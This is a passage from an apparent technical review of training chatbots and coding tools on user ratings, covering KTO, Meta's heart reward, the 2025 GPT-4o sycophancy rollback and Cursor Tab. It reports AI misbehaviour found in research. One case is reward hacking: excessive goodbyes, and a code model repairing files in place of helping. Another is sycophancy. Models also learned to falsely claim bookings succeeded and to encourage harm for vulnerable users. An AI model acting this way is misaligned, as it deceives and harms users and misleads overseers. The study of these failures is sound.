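The correction helped most when few satisfied users acted. On UltraFeedback, the gap was about 0.65 when 10 percent of them acted and 0.10 when 90 percent did. But the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of who liked what are already right. The data show only the product of the chance that a user likes a response and the chance that a satisfied user acts. A copy rate of 12 percent could mean that 20 percent of users liked the response and 60 percent of those copied it, or that 60 percent liked it and 20 percent of those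 copied it. The main tests also started from an existing reward model, which may have made the two chances easier to separate.

### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train the policy on single ratings without a separate classifier. The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO measures each answer in the same way. It reduces the average of

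loss = λ − v(x, y)

where

- v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) and λ = λ_D for an approved answer,
- v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) and λ = λ_U for a rejected one,
- r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is how much more probable the answer has become since training began,
- z₀ is the reference point, and
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights of desirable and undesirable examples.

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, which equals the average r of the policy's own answers. Generating new answers to measure it would be slow, so KTO estimates it from a small batch of existing examples. It pairs each request with the answer to a different request, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative result with 0. If the policy makes everything more probable, z₀ rises along with r and the loss for approved answers does not improve, so the policy has to learn what distinguishes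 approved answers from others.

In this example, β = 0.1, z₀ = 5 and both weights are 1. The user approved a 50-word email of about 67 tokens, and training has made each token about 25 percent more probable, so r is about 15. Then v = σ(0.1 × 10) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.27. The user rejected the 120-word email, but training has made each of its 160 tokens about 10 percent more probable, so r is again about 15. Then v = σ(0.1 × −10) = 0.27 and the loss is 0.73. If further training lowers the rejected email's r to −5, its loss drops to 0.27.

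The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that λ_D times the number of good examples be 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. With 1,000 thumbs-up, 10,000 thumbs-down and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. Setting λ_D to 12 raises the approved email's loss from 0.27 to about 3.2. For tasks where bad answers matter more, such as avoiding toxic language, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones.

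*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compared KTO with DPO by splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against those in the original data.

| Starting model | KTO and DPO after supervised fine-tuning | KTO and DPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4B to 12B | About equal | No significant difference |
| Llama, 7B | About equal | KTO significantly better |
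| Llama, 13B | About equal | KTO better, but not significantly |
| Llama, 30B | About equal | KTO significantly better |

The equal results for small models are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to 7 billion parameters the methods the researchers first compared, including DPO, added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning. KTO's lead in the last column is partly due to DPO's tendency to produce rambling answers and invent whole conversations when the model had not been fine-tuned first. KTO had a clearer advantage on school mathematics problems, where a model based on Mistral-7B solved 40 percent after DPO and 53.5 percent after KTO. When KTO used only one answer from each pair, and so half the data, the model still solved 50 percent.

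To test KTO on unbalanced data, the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the good examples for Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and set λ_D to 13.33. KTO still beat DPO trained on the full dataset. In another test, using Mistral-7B, they kept one answer per request, which cut the data by 72 percent. KTO won 63.1 percent of comparisons against the reference answers and DPO won 60.0 percent, each with a margin of error of nearly four points.

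### When good and bad ratings come from different requests

The researchers had removed good examples at random, whereas the mix of good and bad ratings from real users depends on the task. A chatbot that writes well but programs badly gets thumbs-up mostly on emails and thumbs-down mostly on code, so a model trained on those ratings may learn that code itself is bad.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) address this in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* by using DPO's log ratio as the score of a classifier and training the policy with binary cross-entropy. They prove that for a pair of answers this loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The gap between the two can be large. In the DPO example above, the cross-entropy is 1.22 and the DPO loss is 0.53. To narrow the gap, they subtract from every score the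 midpoint between the average scores of approved and rejected answers, which does a similar job to KTO's z₀.

They also reweight the bad examples. A small program predicts, from the request alone, whether it came with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If 80 percent of requests like the email one came with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down on such a request counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. After reweighting, the rejected examples resemble the approved ones in subject matter.

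Their results are less favourable to KTO. On one public dataset of comparisons, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain. They also simulated user ratings by counting AI-assigned helpfulness scores of 5 as thumbs-up and lower scores as thumbs-down. KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three such datasets, while their method improved it on all three. In another test, where most good examples came from one kind of task and most bad ones from another, KTO made the model worse at the second kind than it had been before. KTO probably needs either a strong starting model or a reasonable overlap between the requests behind good and bad ratings.

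*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right. It reports win rates of 65.9 and 62.3 percent on two test sets, as scored by an automatic judge, but leaves open how to weight good and bad examples.

### Imitating only the approved answers

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the answers that users liked. It adds the approved 50-word email to the training data and discards the rejected 120-word one, which loses the information that 120 words was too many.

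*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) shows that maximising the probability of a good outcome with only yes-or-no labels can lead to imitation. A standard derivation multiplies accepted examples by 1 and rejected ones by 0, so the rejected examples have no effect on training. The researchers rewrote the same goal in terms of bad outcomes, which adds a KL penalty and a term that makes rejected answers less probable.

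The penalty is essential when learning from rejections alone, because training can lower the probability of a bad email without limit, and the bad example doesn't indicate where that probability should go instead. Without the penalty, the policy quickly collapsed. Learning from approvals alone worked with or without it.

They measured the loss of information on a robot that stacks blocks, using recorded attempts.

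| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all attempts, good and bad | 24 |
| Imitating only approved actions | 27 |
| Imitating all attempts, and avoiding rejected actions | 77 |
| All three together | 93 |

Abdolmaleki and colleagues built the dataset with many bad attempts and few approved ones to make this effect strong. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on answers that a reward model had sorted into good and bad. The model learned faster from both kinds together than from either alone, but it began to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

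Training a model to imitate approved answers can appear to work for reasons unrelated to the approval. In the eBay experiment, imitating only five-star titles was no better than imitating every rated title. A developer should therefore compare the result with that of imitating a random sample of answers before crediting the ratings for any improvement.

### Noise, standards and scarce approval

Random rating mistakes do limited damage. If 20 percent of ratings are wrong, a long answer that 90 percent of users would approve gets 74 percent thumbs-up, and a short one that 60 percent would approve gets 56 percent. A classifier with enough data still ranks them correctly. If the mistakes instead come from impatient users who turn half of the long answer's thumbs-up into thumbs-down, the long answer gets 45 percent and the short one gets 60 percent, and more data won't correct the ranking.

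*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) shows the same contrast for comparisons. The researchers reversed some labels based on answer length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. When they reversed at least 20 percent of the labels, a variant of DPO designed to handle noise did worse than plain DPO.

KTO has some protection against wrong labels because its updates shrink when an answer is far from the reference point. In the email example, an approved answer with an r of −55 is 60 below z₀ and receives about a hundredth of the largest possible update. This helps if the user clicked thumbs-up by mistake, but it does harm if the answer was good and merely unlike anything the model would write. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent comparisons. They recommend KTO when the data are already single ratings, especially unbalanced ones.

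When users disagree, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a short email and 40 percent a long one. With β at 0.1, the best policy under DPO still makes the long email more likely if the starting model gave it more than 58 times the probability of the short one, whereas KTO's updates favour the short one. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO resolves every conflict against the minority, which is inconsistent with many theories of fairness.

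Users can also agree about which email is better but rate by different standards. For example, two emails might have a quality of 6 and 7 out of 10, while a lenient user approves anything above 5 and a strict one anything above 8. If the lenient user sees the worse email and the strict user sees the better one, only the worse email gets a thumbs-up. Even if both users rate both emails, the lenient user approves both and the strict user rejects both, so their ratings don't show which is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) points out that only ratings from a user whose threshold lies between the two items can separate them. None of the methods above estimates each user's threshold, and a developer could hardly do so with one or two ratings per person.

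Comparisons avoid the problem, since the same person judges both emails. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) proposes collecting both ratings and comparisons. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary borderline email, so a thumbs-up means that the real email was better than the imaginary one. The paper identifies a realistic setting in which, for a fixed budget, a mixture of the two gives more accurate scores than either alone.

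Rare approval is most damaging when a model is trained to imitate approved messages. At one heart per thousand messages, a developer would need 13 million messages to get as many examples as the 13,000 in InstructGPT's supervised stage. KTO could use the other messages as bad examples, but λ_D, the weight on good examples, would have to be about 1,000 or more, so one accidental heart would count as much as a thousand unmarked answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested ratios only as low as one good example for every ten bad ones. Rare approval is less of a problem for a classifier because it can pool hearts from many topics, but Meta's 100,000 hearts represent about 100 million messages.

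A developer with fewer users can start from a small set of human comparisons. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) uses such a set to assign provisional labels to unpaired answers, then trains on both. The provisional labels add training data, but they repeat any errors or gaps in the original comparisons.

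## Ratings as a reward in live chatbots, 2025–2026

Meta and OpenAI have both used ratings from ordinary users to train chatbots that millions of people use, and both have described the results. Meta's chatbot received more heart reactions but gave less helpful answers. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model had begun to flatter people, and named thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of several likely causes.

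### Longer chats and agreeable answers

Chai Research, an entertainment company, was already using its customers' behaviour as a reward in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) derived labels automatically from conversations and trained a reward model on them. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the system discarded those with low scores, without changing the language model itself. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70 percent and retention by more than 30 percent.

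Lu and colleagues, who used the same technique at Chai, describe engagement as a proxy for response quality. Rewarding engagement does not favour true replies over false ones.

Paid raters have a related bias toward answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants and found that all of them changed their answers to please the user, for example by abandoning a correct answer when the user questioned it. In comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, the researchers found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. When the user was mistaken, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

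Sycophancy can therefore arise without user ratings. But a company can tell its raters to check facts and pay them for the time, while a user who is told that an angry email is ready to send has little reason to seek a second opinion before pressing thumbs-up.

### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down with retention, which they defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They controlled for how many prompts each person had sent on the first day and how often they had generated images.

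The odds of retention were 8 percent higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies with a heart, 5 percent higher for the same increase in thumbs-up, and 7 percent lower for the same increase in thumbs-down.

These differences are small. If a new user who gives no hearts to ten replies has a 40 percent chance of returning, one who gives a heart to one of the ten has about a 42 percent chance. The link may not be causal, since people who enjoy chatting may be more likely both to give hearts and to return. Getting more hearts from the same people would therefore not necessarily make them more likely to come back.

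The researchers trained a classifier on the million examples described earlier, starting from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Given up to ten turns of conversation, the classifier predicted whether the latest reply would get a heart. On conversations from after the training period, it scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time.

A second test was closer to how Meta wanted to use the classifier. Ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers averaged the predicted chance of a heart for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried the same versions. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score, along with other checks, to block the release of a version that users would like less.

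However, none of those ten versions had trained directly on hearts. A score that predicts reactions well among models not trained to raise it can become less reliable once a model is trained to do so.

The researchers also knew about two faults in the classifier. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so they expected it to improve only tone and style. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, so the team kept them and used a separate safety reward to counter the bias.

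### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Meta started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already followed instructions. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best. Training then moved the Llama model towards that answer, with a KL penalty as in InstructGPT.

Training used three rewards, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward came from raters' comparisons, the safety reward from raters' judgements of harmful answers, and the third from the heart classifier. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The researchers trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, then randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

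| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on a separate test | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight and 28 percent with the larger one. Hearts are rare, so these increases amount to about 97 extra hearts per million replies (95 percent range 7 to 187) and 280 extra hearts per million (187 to 374). Han and colleagues calculated these ranges as if every reply were independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the true ranges are probably wider. The evidence for the smaller gain is therefore weak, while the larger gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

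They put the loss of helpfulness at 4 percent for the smaller weight and 16 percent for the larger. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original version's answer to the most heart-driven version's about 56 percent of the time. For the smaller weight, the figure is about 52 percent. Helpfulness did fall by this measure, but most users would probably not have noticed the loss in a single answer.

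The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. In one conversation with the version with the larger weight, a user repeatedly typed gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

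This is reward hacking, but the goodbyes account for little of the 28 percent increase. If replies with "bye" still drew hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would increase total hearts by only about 2 percent. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Whether a warmer tone is an improvement depends on what people want from the chatbot. The live results cover hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether the extra hearts reflected lasting satisfaction, which is what Meta had chosen hearts to measure.

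### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared example, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking psychiatric medication.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

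The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward, which had previously limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

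In an invented example, a user asks whether an angry email to a manager is ready to send. One answer honestly advises waiting a day, and another flatters the user by praising their courage. Suppose the existing rewards favour the honest answer by 0.3 points, and three separate changes each move the balance 0.12 points towards the flattering one. Any one change would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.18 points, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, and training would make flattery more likely.

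*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback. It also describes thumb ratings as one of the usual ways OpenAI teaches its models how to behave. This suggests that the problem lay in how the company used and weighted the ratings, rather than in using them at all. Neither account includes a test of the same update without the thumb reward, which would be the most direct way to measure the reward's contribution.

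The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and several were worried about its tone. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

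The A/B test was very unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumb ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. If training has taught a model to get thumbs-up through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs-up. The testers were useful because they judged the model by a standard that was not part of its reward.

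In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of *The New York Times* gave a fuller account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions, and that users preferred this one and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it prolonged conversations and validated the user too much, but OpenAI chose it because of the test results.

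OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' judgement, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on ways to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term.

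### Learning which users to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether training on ratings could lead to worse behaviour than flattering users for a thumbs-up. The experiments used simulated users because encouraging real people to take drugs or commit theft would be unethical.

Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The chatbot was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training. The researchers collected replies with especially good or bad ratings, trained the chatbot on them with KTO, and repeated the process with the new version. They tried four situations:

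- **Emotional support:** Users wanted approval for a harmful habit or plan. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft.
- **Booking:** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
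- **Politics:** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the chatbot's bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for emotional support, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Most approved of sound advice, and a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour mainly in their conversations.

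If 2 of 100 users approve only of encouragement and the other 98 only of sound advice, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it approves of gets all 100, so training favours it even though the vulnerable group is tiny.

In the main experiment, the descriptions hinted that members of the minority were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The researchers found the same effect without such hints, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. They also found harmful behaviour after training Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

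This kind of targeting is a greater risk with users than with raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. But a user may reveal loneliness, political views or a drinking problem in the conversation they rate, and a chatbot with memory can carry those details into later conversations.

The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

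The experiment shows that a common training method can find such strategies when some ratings reward them, but not how often real users give such ratings. Williams and colleagues describe the advice scenario as unrealistic. Their simulated users also rated every conversation, whereas real people rarely rate anything. If users rated one reply in a hundred, a chatbot would receive far fewer examples from any small group, although a company with hundreds of millions of users might still collect enough.

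### Better help, lower ratings

Users may also undervalue an accurate assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four assistants by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. One was told to put accuracy first and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two were told to be agreeable, one mildly and the other almost unconditionally. The fourth had no special instructions.

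The researchers first asked the assistants factual questions and repeatedly pressed them to accept a wrong or alternative answer. The accurate assistant scored 81.9 percent under this pressure, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary one and 8.7 percent for the most agreeable one.

People then used the assistants without being told which instructions each one had. In one study, 200 participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 participants wrote two emails, one a complaint about a noisy neighbour, and revised them with an assistant's feedback. Participants found the accurate assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The grades that another language model gave the finished emails did not differ significantly between the groups.

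The accurate assistant therefore received worse ratings without producing measurably better emails. Its advantage was in answering factual questions under pressure, which neither task involved. People did not rate either agreeable assistant significantly higher than the ordinary one, which gives some reason to doubt that they always want more flattery. But the ordinary assistant was already quite agreeable. On one test, it sided with the user's stated opinion 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accurate assistant.

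Good ratings can also measure something other than the benefit a product is meant to provide. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied prompts that guided people through writing a letter or reflection about gratitude. Among the 110 participants who rated at least one prompt, those who liked more of them reported a better experience with the tool, but their likes were not significantly related to changes in their well-being over the session. A study of that size could easily miss a weak relationship, but a developer who used the likes as a reward would mainly be training for a pleasant experience.

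AI systems that develop other models face the same problem. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each fine-tuned a base model, then had three more days to improve it with access to people's votes. Eight of the ten raised their model's human rating relative to a common reference. Some of the gains came from fixing faults in the answers, and others from changing how the answers looked. Safety worsened in some of the models whose ratings improved, and scores on standard tests did not consistently rise with the human ratings.

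### Why companies still want user ratings

The main argument for user ratings is that hired raters and researchers are a small and unusual group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned the preferences of a specific set of people, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers.

Users also notice problems that a strong model misses. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash real complaints about earlier answers, it resolved 89 percent of them, and 70 percent when it had to improve the answers without seeing the complaints. The size of the gain is uncertain because automatic and human checks on these complaints agreed only weakly. The gain also comes from written feedback, not thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

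Companies also have commercial reasons to use ratings as a reward. Williams and colleagues point out that companies get user ratings for free, that satisfied users tend to use a product more, and that ratings could help a chatbot adapt to each person. But a chatbot that adapts to what each user rewards will also adapt to users who reward bad advice, which is the risk they found.

The evidence supports using ratings to find faults more than using them as a training target. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong, and Meta's classifier predicted the reactions to ten new versions very well. In both uses, people can investigate a surprising result before acting on it. When the rating becomes a reward, training reinforces whatever raises it, including behavior nobody has thought to investigate.

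### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to give ratings a small weight. Meta's version with a weight of 0.1 did not begin producing repeated goodbyes, and Han and colleagues considered it a healthy balance. But the smaller weight mostly reduced the benefit and the harms together. Compared with the larger weight, it produced about 35 percent of the gain in hearts, 28 percent of the loss in helpfulness and about 60 percent of the increase in "bye". Given the uncertainty in the number of hearts, this is not clear evidence that small weights offer a better trade-off.

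A separate safety reward seems to have limited the harm in Meta's experiment but not prevented it. Unsafe answers rose from 11.4 percent to just under 13 percent, but did not rise further when the weight on hearts tripled. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, which they had not tried, that would give the heart reward only to replies with an already high helpfulness score. The chatbot would still be rewarded for saying goodbye to someone who had just thanked it, but not for saying goodbye in response to gibberish.

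Another approach is to add safety examples to the training data. Williams and colleagues used examples from public datasets, up to 75 percent of the total, and found that this did little to reduce harmful behaviour. It improved the models' scores on public tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence.

Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but no version of this filter worked well in every scenario. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about its success, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter did not flag as harmful. In the emotional support and political scenarios, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but training on the remaining borderline cases still taught the chatbot to produce worse ones.

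In its first response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that feels good at first and turns out badly, since a user who was encouraged to send an angry email may think less of the chatbot a week later if the email caused trouble. But long-term outcomes are harder to connect to any one answer. Han and colleagues found that retention was much harder to predict from a chatbot's replies than hearts were.

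Rewarding retention can also encourage sycophancy. If the *New York Times* account is right, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o brought people back most reliably, so a reward based on daily visits would have favoured it. Asking users weeks later whether the advice had worked would be a better measure, but it would take longer and depend on people answering.

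## Acceptance and edits as a reward in coding tools, 2025–2026

Heart and thumb ratings record how a user felt about an answer. A code editor can also record what the user did next, such as whether they inserted the suggested code and whether it was still there an hour later. Cursor has described in some detail how it trains the models in its editor on this behaviour. Its figures are self-reported and have no margins of error.

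### The reward behind Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The service handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Often the model cannot predict what the programmer wants, and a wrong guess is distracting, so the tool also needs a way to decide when to show nothing. One solution is a separate filter, which GitHub's assistant Copilot used, according to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (September 2025), explains that Cursor instead trained the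 Tab model itself to hold back because the model already had a detailed representation of the code, which a small filter lacks.

They illustrate the method with three rewards: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then

expected reward for showing = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when p is above 25 percent. The average reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10 percent chance. For any other threshold t, the company could set the reward to 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more.

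Cursor's reward differs from the accept rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept. A model trained only to raise the accept rate would show just the few suggestions most likely to be accepted. Under Cursor's reward, a suggestion with a 30 percent chance of being accepted is still worth showing, even if it lowers the accept rate.

### Why the data must come from the current model

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient method, which estimates how to change the parameters to increase the average reward:

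∇ average reward = E[ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

- s is the situation, meaning the code and the position of the cursor.
- a is what the model does, either a particular suggestion or nothing.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to a.
- R is the reward.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters.
- E is an average over what the current model does.

Training makes each recorded suggestion more or less probable in proportion to its reward, which is 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it. If users accept a suggestion 40 of the 100 times they see it, the acceptances push its probability up by 40 × 0.75 = 30 units and the rejections push it down by 60 × 0.25 = 15, so it becomes more probable. If they accept it only 10 times, the upward push is 7.5 and the downward push is 22.5, so it becomes less probable. These rewards come directly from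 users' reactions, whereas InstructGPT and Meta's heart experiment used a reward model's predictions.

The average has to be taken over the current model's suggestions. Suppose the model proposes version A of an edit 80 percent of the time and version B 20 percent, and an update reverses these shares. The old records contain four As for every B, so an update calculated from them would be right for the old model but not the new one. They also contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes. Cursor therefore releases each updated version (checkpoint) and collects fresh reactions before the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and on an average day 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

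Live data also provide only one suggestion and one reaction per request, which rules out methods that compare several answers to the same request. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's approach that uses a form of PPO for this reason. Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. But the project had too few users to provide enough training data, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. By those scores, which may not match programmers' judgments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5.

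### Fewer suggestions, accepted more often

Cursor's new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both models received the same number of requests, users accepted only about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The main benefit was fewer interruptions. Suppose users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model and rejected 700. The new model would show 790, of which users would accept about 303 and reject 487. If a perfect filter had removed 210 of the old model's rejected suggestions, the accept rate would have risen by 27 percent. Real filters make mistakes, so the suggestions probably improved too, but most of the reported gain could have come from showing fewer of them.

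GitHub published similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions in November 2025. The last column assumes an equal number of opportunities to make a suggestion.

| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
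| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

GitHub's reward had instead come from a large reasoning model that graded suggestions by written criteria. GitHub used acceptances in live tests to decide which version to release. A company can therefore get Cursor's result without training directly on acceptances.

A separate filter can also raise the accept rate. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, trained filters on accepted and rejected suggestions in JetBrains' code editors, where users had accepted about 31 percent of the suggestions they saw. The filters raised the accept rate by 33 to 48 percent, depending on the programming language, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent. The falls were not statistically significant, but each group had only 62 to 151 users, so the tests could easily have missed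 a real loss.

Filtering also makes it harder to collect the next round of data, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to gather unbiased training data. Cursor's method partly avoids this problem because the model acts somewhat at random while it learns, but the model still learns little about suggestions it has almost stopped making.

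### What an acceptance leaves out

Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, about a rival code editor, argues that an accept rate can be too high, since a company can raise it by making fewer suggestions. Cognition kept the frequency of predictions constant and aimed for more accepted code. It reports an average of 54 percent more characters per prediction at the same accept rate. Cognition also ran into reward hacking during training. When a user had just typed "def", the start of a Python function, the model tried to return the file to a runnable state instead of helping write the function.

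Some users also called the model too aggressive while others called it too timid, so Cognition added a setting to adjust this. Their preferences correspond to different values of t in Cursor's reward.

Coding tools can also measure how much accepted code users keep. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) counts the accepted characters that users have not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes. In one live test of a new model, the number of accepted suggestions showed no statistically significant change, but the characters retained after 30 seconds fell by 13 percent. The two measures can also improve together. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12 percent higher accept rate and 20 percent more retained characters for another Copilot model.

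Microsoft also found that users' reactions depend on the editor as much as on the model. Users had been dismissing suggestions that they had already ignored once and that reappeared in another form. When the editor stopped showing these again, dismissals fell by 22 percent with the same model. A reward based on dismissals would have penalised the model for a fault in the editor.

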